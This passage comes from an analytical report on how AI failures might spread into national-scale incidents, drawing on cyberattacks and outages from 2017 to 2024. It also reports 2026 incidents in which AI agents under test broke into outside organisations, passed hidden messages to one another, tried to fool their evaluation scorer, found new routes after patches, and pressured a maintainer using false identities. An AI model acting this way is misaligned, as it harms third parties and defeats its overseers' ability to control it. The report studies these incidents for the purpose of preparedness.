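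Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the best-known victims of WannaCry, though the attack did not specifically target it. At 4 pm NHS England declared a major incident. The attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected computers at 595 family doctors' practices, according to Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds*. Hospitals and surgeries cancelled 19,500 appointments, and five hospitals diverted ambulances, Hern (2017) reported in the Guardian. Officials considered the cost to the NHS impossible to calculate, according to *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, by lawyers at the firm Penningtons.

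Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got a reply. A security researcher registered the address that evening, which ended the spread, and new infections largely stopped doing harm. Files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic security would have prevented it, in a statement reprinted in ICO's *NHS cyber attack*.

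Six weeks later, on 27 June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya to cripple critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The attackers hid it in an update to MeDoc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. Once inside a company's network, it spread by exploiting a Windows flaw and reusing administrators' passwords. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom was useless because victims had no real way to decrypt their data, as Bad.Technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage* explains.

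Foreign companies with business in Ukraine used the same accounting program, and their internal networks reached around the world. The victims included the shipping company Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and the drug maker Merck. *NotPetya/ExPetr Cyberattack Case Study*, an unsigned web page from sands-mvcc, reports more than 2,000 affected organisations in at least 64 countries and a recovery time of weeks to months. These figures are best treated as rough.

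The cyberattack on Maersk disrupted its operations for days. In its teaching case, Columbia SIPA (2022), a school of public policy, stresses two precautions against such an attack, a sound plan for recovering data and network segmentation, which means putting barriers between parts of a company's network. Both seem just as useful against a runaway AI agent.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, a figure repeated in Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists*, but it may leave out a good deal. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed the losses from the companies that NotPetya hit to the companies that bought from them. It found that the disruption to customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with fewer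 alternative suppliers lost more. The first version of the study put the customers' losses alone at $15 billion, according to Roland (2020) in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. That is more than the usual figure for the whole attack, so the two estimates must measure different things. Many customers coped by borrowing from their banks, which charged them higher interest.

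These two cases are the baseline for a large conventional cyberattack. The malware spread in hours, repairs took days to months, and working out who was responsible took months. NotPetya is the more instructive case because most of its known cost fell far outside the apparent target. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) describes the spread as inadvertent. The attackers had chosen Ukraine, but after the release they had no practical way to keep the malware there, which shows that an attacker can lose control of software that contains no AI.

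Of these cases, the NotPetya attack on Ukraine in June 2017 may have come closest to a national-scale incident. It disrupted banks, transport and government offices across the country on the same day, as the attackers intended.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a sensor on each computer it protects, and the company regularly sends these sensors small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files, Channel File 291, crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Many restarted, read the file and crashed again. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and health services, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*.

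The cause was a counting error. The file required the sensor to compare 21 pieces of information, but the part of the sensor that did the comparing received only 20, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). When the sensor tried to read the last one, there was nothing valid to read, and it crashed. Because the sensor runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed with it. CrowdStrike had a program for catching bad files, but it was also set up for 21 pieces of information, so the file passed. The error had been in the sensor since a version released in February, but it did no harm for five months because no file had made the sensor read the missing item.

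CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file, but that did not help computers that crashed before they could download the replacement, so staff had to repair many machines one at a time. More than 97% of the sensors were back online by 24 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. These figures do not measure whether services had recovered. An airline can have every computer working again while its crews and aircraft are still in the wrong cities.

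This failure is the best precedent for one in an AI system that many organisations depend on. Nothing spread from one victim to another, so isolating the broken computers protected nobody. The customers had done nothing wrong, and all they had in common was their supplier. Careful organisations tend to buy security software, so the failure fell partly on those that had tried hardest to be safe.

A faulty AI model could be harder to detect and fix. The Windows computers in the CrowdStrike outage failed at once, visibly and in the same way, whereas a model that began to give wrong answers might keep running for weeks and affect each customer differently. CrowdStrike could also identify a single bad file and tell everyone to delete it, but a developer might not find anything so definite in a model's weights.

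### The six cases compared

| Case | Cause | Harm intended? | How it spread | Reach | How long it lasted | Estimated cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Misjudged copying rule in a self-spreading program | No, though the break-ins were deliberate | Two software flaws, guessed passwords, trusted connections | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | About 2 days at most sites | $100,000 to $10 million | Patches and removal, mostly by university experts |
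| Blackout, August 2003 | Overgrown trees, failed alarm software, operators' inaction | No | Overloads passing from line to line | Area with 50 million people | Up to 4 days; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US | The grid split into islands, then operators restored power |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Large automated sale in a nervous market | Not by the seller | Trading programs reacting to one another | US futures and share markets | About half an hour | No agreed total | A pause in trading and the return of buyers |
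| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransomware | Yes | Windows flaw | More than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries | Spread curbed the same day; repairs took longer | Not calculable for the NHS | Kill switch, then repairs |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive malware | Yes, in Ukraine | Corrupted software update, Windows flaw, reused passwords | Roughly 2,000 organisations in 64 countries | Days at Maersk; weeks or months for a full recovery | About $10 billion, perhaps much more | Victims rebuilt their systems |
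| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | No | The supplier's normal updates | About 8.5 million computers | Hours for many; 10 days for about 99% | No official total | Withdrawal of the file, then repairs |

The costs are only loosely comparable because they come from different decades and mix lost output, lost profits and staff time. Still, damage does not depend on malice. The accidental blackout may have cost about as much as NotPetya, which a military agency designed to be destructive. These six cases were picked for their variety, so they can't show how often accidents are worse than attacks, but they suggest that responders should not take a very large disruption as evidence of an attack.

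These disruptions are also evidence against the idea that AI incidents would move at an entirely new speed. The fastest part of the 2003 cascade took about six minutes, and the worst of the Flash Crash did not take much longer. Both moved too fast for a meeting of officials to affect the outcome.

### What none of these programs could do

Unlike a capable AI agent, none of the programs involved in these six cases could choose a new method when something blocked the old one.

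The Morris worm could not adapt when an attack failed. It is the clearest example of this limit because people analyzed it so thoroughly. Its attack on the user-lookup program worked only on VAX computers. On Sun computers, the only other type the worm could infect, the attack only crashed the program. Spafford thought a programmer could have written a Sun version within hours, but the worm could not write code. At the University of Pennsylvania, logs recorded 210 attempts over 12 hours to break into machines that were not vulnerable. Staff at Purdue found that they could keep the worm out by creating a folder named "sh" where it stored its temporary files. The worm needed that name for one of its own files and had no instructions for dealing with a folder that already used it.

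WannaCry had a similar weakness, since registering one web address was enough to stop it. The program that sold the E-mini contracts had no rule for slowing down when prices collapsed. CrowdStrike's file and the sagging power lines had no goal to pursue by other means.

Fixed code can look more adaptable than it is. When Purdue's patched machines became infected again, the worm had used another of the routes that Morris built in from the start, though it must have seemed to have got around the patch. It had a limited number of routes, and closing them all stopped it. An AI agent facing the same obstacle could in principle read the error message, work out why the attempt had failed and write a different attack.

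In many conventional cyberattacks, intruders work by hand and change their approach when defenders shut them out, so responders are used to opponents who adapt. But there are only so many skilled intruders, and each can attend to only a few networks at a time. WannaCry reached 200,000 computers because no person had to guide it. So far, attackers have mostly had to choose between a program that spreads widely and a person who can think, but an AI agent might do both.

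### Whether adaptation matters

Fixed code has already caused national disruption, so an incident on that scale does not require an agent that invents new attacks. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage with methods chosen in advance. A counting error involving a CrowdStrike file disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals, even though it was not an attack.

Security researchers were making a version of this argument long before current AI. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) reports an estimate by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute in California. They estimated that the worst plausible worm would cause about $50 billion in damage in the United States alone, assuming it attacked commonly used Windows services. The estimate was crude, but in 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya did attack a common Windows service. They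 did less damage than that, possibly because the estimate was too high or because nobody had built the worst possible worm.

The reply is right that a national-scale AI incident could start with an ordinary mistake in a widely used model. Planners who wait for proof that agents can adapt may prepare too late. Many sensible precautions are the same either way, such as releasing updates to a few customers first, keeping separate backups and having a manual or simpler way to keep a service going.

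It is less convincing about how an incident ends. In the three malware cases, each defence kept working once it was in place. The worm did not find a way past the folder at Purdue, and WannaCry did not switch to another web address. Responders could therefore publish one fix and trust that repaired machines would stay clean. Against a program that adapts, they would have to keep watching repaired machines, and they might hesitate to publish a fix that the program could also read.

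How much adaptation matters depends on whether the cause is still active during the response. By the time most people knew about the blackout or the CrowdStrike update, the damage was done and the remaining task was restoration, which would have been no harder if the cause had been able to adapt. Adaptation would make the most difference in an incident like the Morris worm or WannaCry, where responders were trying to stop a program that was still running.

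## What real incidents with AI agents have shown

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into real organisations, sometimes for spies or criminals and sometimes without anyone telling them to. In the best-documented case, the agents found another route within days after engineers closed the first, which the Morris worm and WannaCry could not have done. As far as anyone knows, none of these incidents stopped essential services in several sectors. But they are the best evidence of how an AI incident might start and how long the victims might wait to learn its cause.

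### Agents working for spies and criminals

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. The attackers used Claude Code, an agent for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

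Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the attackers' accounts and notified affected organisations. It could do this because the model ran on Anthropic's own service, where staff could see the attackers' requests. The evidence comes from Anthropic alone, which did not publish the technical traces that outsiders would need to check it. Anthropic also admitted that the agent's output sometimes overstated its success, for instance by listing passwords that did not work.

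No single company can shut down ARTEX in the same way. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It directs several AI agents but has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek or another developer. If one developer bans an attacker, the attacker can switch to another developer's model. Someone using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Autumn-27 withdrew it in October, but copies and a commercial edition are still in circulation.

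The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, roughly three months after the tool's first known misuse. In a statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), the FBI said that both criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, and that it could take them from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

The number of victims is less clear. In October attackers used a compromise at the software company ConnectWise to try to reach its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, but the FBI later mentioned only attempts to log in ("attempted authentication"). The security company Huntress found that the attackers had compromised the systems of at least 162 customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX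 Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of Infosecurity Magazine's figure.

The confirmed harm is mostly stolen data. In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI's list of targeted sectors also includes energy, health care and telecommunications, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the FBI did not name any hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

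Sources differ on how much skill these attacks still need. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. *It's not personal, it's just business*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, argues that AI systems still need skilled supervision, and that a novice may not know what to do when one goes wrong. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents at work on its decoy systems, but could not verify the successes that the agents reported elsewhere. Both views could be right, because an unskilled attacker who can easily try 2,000 organisations doesn't need a high success rate.

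### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so for OpenAI it was a control incident. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published detailed accounts that August.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

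Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Agents given one often started looking for a way to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and used flaws in the same service to reach the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Tens of thousands of agents ran in the test, so most never took part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it quickly.

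The investigators also read the agents' recorded reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. Agents described the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because it might help the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face looked like a place where they might find out. The agents were not after money or trying to damage Hugging Face.

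OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were reaching the internet through a different flaw.

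They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies.

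Hugging Face noticed the break-in through its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. By then the company had reported the attack to the police, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, the commercial AI models they tried first refused to process the evidence, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

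On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a worried customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. While investigating them, it found Hugging Face credentials in files that other agents had stored. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of the credentials and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

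It took nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with OpenAI. Neither company could have made the connection alone, because each had half the evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Stopping the agents also took more than one step. The agents that set off the alert on 19 July used a different internal model and had regained administrator access through material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still running.

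This evidence is unusually good for a control incident, though it has limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them but provided about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their work did not cover the company's response, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. It seems credible mainly because it is so unflattering to the company.

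### Other tests that reached outsiders

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. According to TechRadar, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests. This was a much more ordinary failure than the one at OpenAI. It is weak evidence that the models would knowingly attack a real company, although real people did install the malicious package.

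Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safeguards turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions outside the exercise. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm and published its findings on 4 August.

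In the Australian incident, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, not to hack anything. This was an internal test, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

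The government had not noticed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also ask why not, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found out only when it reviewed billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next:

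- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, agency staff saw it in a daily check.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the flaw was real.
- About nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

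OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government caused the last nine days of it. OpenAI would presumably have had a faster response if it had marked the email urgent and telephoned a minister.

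The known delays for incidents in which agents acted without instructions vary widely:

| Incident | When it happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 9 days until Hugging Face learned whose agents they were |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 2026 | Public report on 4 August |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Tests from April 2026 | Public disclosure on 30 July |
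| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 72 days until detection |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) | 83 or 84 days until notice, depending on the time zone |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May 2026 | About four months until Google confirmed it |

Hugging Face, the victim that noticed the break-in itself and published an account within days, also got its answer fastest. That may be partly luck, but an organisation that isn't looking for break-ins has to wait for the developer to find them.

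### How far to trust evidence from tests

It is unclear whether any of this would happen outside a test. The research model at OpenAI was a prototype, and OpenAI says the safeguards around its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It is also unusual for an agent to have an impossible task and a scorer to fool. The British result works out at 8% of runs, but this is not an estimate of how many office agents would misbehave, because the institute designed its tests to show the most that the models could do.

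Still, the owners of the affected systems had not agreed to be part of a test, and TechRadar notes that none of the victims was training or evaluating an advanced agent when it was hit. Developers have good reasons to keep running such tests, since they need to know what a model can do before they release it, and they know least about the newest models. A national-scale incident could therefore begin in a test. The reduced safeguards make these cases less representative of the agents that businesses use, but testing with reduced safeguards is a normal part of how AI companies work.

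Counts of incidents don't show how common the problem is. Mitiga's co-founder, writing in TechRadar, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed by October 2026, and estimates that the real number is above 80. METR had documented 44 cases by the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but METR's list also includes agents that faked results, which need not affect outsiders. Nobody has a good figure for the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and at that scale misconduct could be extremely rare per run and still happen regularly. If it occurred once in 100 million runs, a billion runs would produce about ten cases.

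### What this implies for a national incident

The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can start a serious intrusion that nobody ordered, and that it may look like a crime to the victim. If the same thing happened to a water company, officials would probably first look for a hostile state or a criminal gang, and they might keep looking until a developer checked its own records. Hugging Face and OpenAI were technology companies that already knew each other and cooperated, and they still needed nine days. A water company and a developer it had never dealt with could easily need longer.

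The attack also gives some reason to worry that many agents could go wrong together. Hundreds of agents moved from other work to the same target within hours. But they had similar tasks, shared a set of credentials and had a place to exchange messages. Agents that work for separate hospitals and banks might run on the same model without any of those things, and there is no evidence yet that they would coordinate.

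The fact that services kept running is limited reassurance, because the agents had no reason to shut anything down. Those at Hugging Face were looking for information, and the one in Australia was looking for statistics. None of the agents that acted without instructions is known to have reached the controls of a power station or a hospital ward, so these cases don't show how much damage an agent would do there. The one outage was at OpenAI itself, where agents overloaded the package service. They were not trying to crash it, and they needed it for their own messages. An agent with access to a hospital's booking system could cause a similar failure just by using it too much.

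These cases also do not show that people would be unable to stop such agents. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, and the company then shut out the rest. OpenAI could switch off the model behind most of the attack, although it missed a copy at first. The incident therefore fell well short of loss of control. An attacker's agents could be harder to stop, because ARTEX works with many models and nobody can withdraw them all.

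The widest disruption of this period may have had nothing to do with agents. Over several days in November 2026, flights stopped across the United States, banking services at JPMorgan Chase failed, and Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency had outages. Officials blamed faulty updates and technical errors, and denied that a cyberattack was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. Senator Mark Warner suspected that AI had contributed indirectly, through rushed patches for flaws that AI tools had found. Four days after the flights stopped, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the root cause was still unclear.

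## How an AI failure would spread between sectors

For a failure to become national, it has to get from one organisation to many and from one sector to the next. It could do so in five ways:

- A model or cloud service that many organisations share stops working.
- Separate but similar models make the same mistake.
- Agents carry a fault or an intrusion through accounts and software supplies.
- Automated systems react to one another.
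- Physical services fail because they need power, communications or payments.

All five existed in some form before current AI, and there is little direct evidence of how much AI adds to them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Only 23 of them dealt with how failures spread between systems, while 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend.

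### A shared model or cloud service fails

A bank, a hospital and a railway might buy software from three vendors whose products all send requests to the same AI model. If the model's servers stop responding, all three products stop working unless the vendors built in a simpler fallback. Managers at the three organizations may not know that they share a supplier, because each organization has a contract only with its own vendor.

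The faulty CrowdStrike update spread this way without any AI, and so do ordinary cloud outages. Because of recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank of England warned financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026).

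AI adds another layer of shared suppliers. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The 44% figure may understate how much firms depend on the same suppliers, because models from different developers can run in the same company's data centres.

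An AI model can also fail without an outage, by continuing to answer while its answers get worse. A developer that hosts the model can restore an earlier version for all its customers at once. But as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Each operator has to replace its own. However, a hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it when the developer's servers fail.

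Engineers call several failures with one shared cause a common-cause failure. It matters because it can defeat backups. The nuclear industry led the work on how to calculate the risk, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975, according to lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The simplest method can be adapted to AI like this. Let each of n operators fail with probability p in a given month, and let a share b of those failures come from a cause that hits everyone. The probability that all n fail together is then:

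b × p + ((1 − b) × p)^n

The first term is the chance that a common cause makes all the operators fail in a given month, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately in that month. With five operators, a 1% monthly chance of failure for each, and a common cause behind a tenth of the failures (n = 5, p = 0.01, b = 0.1), the first term is 0.001 and the second is negligible. If all the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01⁵, or 0.0000000001. The five would therefore fail together about once in 83 years with the common cause and about once in 800 million years without it.

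These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the value of b for AI services, but the formula still shows which precautions matter. Going from five operators to fifty leaves the probability of a joint failure at about 0.001, so having more organisations doesn't help if they share the weakness. Reducing b to 0.01 makes a joint failure ten times less likely.

The calculation also assumes that a common cause takes down every member of the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from an engineering software manual, explains. In practice, some operators would have a fallback or an older version of the software. The formula also leaves out how long the failure lasts and whether the operators can do without the AI system. So 0.001 is the chance that five AI systems fail together, and the chance of a national-scale incident would be lower.

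### Similar models make the same mistake

Models from different companies, running in different data centres, can still fail together because developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. If an unusual situation arises in many places at once, such as a kind of storm that hardly appears in the training data, several models may misinterpret it in the same way, and their users may act on the same bad advice. The services would all still be running, and a manager who checks one model against another may take their agreement as confirmation.

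*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice exam questions to measure how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. This suggests that better models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

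Tests in narrower fields also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving exactly together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

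Shared errors also get into software, which matters more as operators use AI to write it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program from the same specification. This time AI coding agents wrote the programs, 48 of which passed a first screening. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

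But the human programmers of 1986 also failed together more often than chance would predict, so this weakness isn't peculiar to AI. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about 68% of the possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting delivered only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

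A good objection to most of these measurements is that shared errors may only reflect hard questions, just as two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed exam data like that used by Kim and colleagues and allowed for the difficulty of each question. The correlations shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative. The objection comes from researchers who already took the problem seriously. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Raghavan and a co-author with the first formal account of the problem.

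But the correction can hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues had to infer which questions were hard from how many models got them wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method counts the questions they miss because of it as hard. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it came back as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the questions were hard or OpenAI's models shared a blind spot.

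This dispute matters to emergency planners mainly because the remedy depends on the cause. If every model misjudges a storm, operators are in trouble whether the storm was hard to predict or the models shared a blind spot. A second supplier helps if only some models have the blind spot. If the situation is hard to predict, operators need other information or a larger margin of safety.

Philosophers and computer scientists have also debated whether it is bad for everyone to use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that this is less of a problem than critics suppose, and warns against arguing by analogy with crop failure in monoculture farming. But the paper is about decisions such as hiring and lending, and the objections it answers concern unfair exclusion, people's agency and the loss of information. The problem for a power grid is different, because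 a grid can often absorb one bad decision but not fifty at once.

People who read the same textbooks also share mistakes. AI mainly increases the scale, because a few models could end up making or shaping decisions in thousands of organisations. A single organisation can have the same problem if it uses one agent to check another and both run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such agents can fail simultaneously on the same inputs.

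### Agents carry a fault or an intrusion

Organisations constantly give one another accounts, passwords and software. An agent could use these connections to spread:

1. It starts with legitimate or stolen access to one organisation.
2. It searches files and messages for credentials that work elsewhere, or gets into software that the organisation sends to its customers.
3. It enters a second organisation and works out how the systems there are arranged.
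4. It repeats the search, possibly with several copies working in parallel.

NotPetya spread between sectors without AI, but an AI agent can choose its next step based on what it finds, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. An error can also spread without a break-in. If a hospital's agent enters the wrong stock level for a drug in a shared database, the supplier's ordering agent may act on it, and every record will then match the error.

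How far an intrusion gets depends on how fast it spreads and how soon someone stops it. If the number of affected organisations doubles every d hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a response that takes T hours. T runs from the start of the problem to its containment. Thapa and colleagues list the steps as detecting the problem, checking the alert, working out what it means, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked.

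| Doubling time (d) | Response after 6 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 hours | About 3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 hours | About 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |

If the number of affected organisations doubles every two hours, it will be 512 times as large after a day as after six hours, so a slow response leaves far more to fix. Slowing the spread works just as well as responding faster. If the spread began with one organisation and barriers between networks lengthened the doubling time from two hours to four, 64 organisations would be affected after a day instead of 4,096.

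These figures are also illustrative, and the formula fails when extended too far. The agents at Hugging Face had access for about two days, which at a doubling every two hours would mean more than 16 million affected organisations. In fact, beyond Hugging Face, they used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. They were not trying to spread, but even a program that tries to spread runs out of easy targets, meets systems it can't enter and attracts attention. The formula assumes a constant doubling time and a response that works everywhere at once. No known incident with AI agents has spread between organisations nearly this fast.

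### Automated systems react to one another

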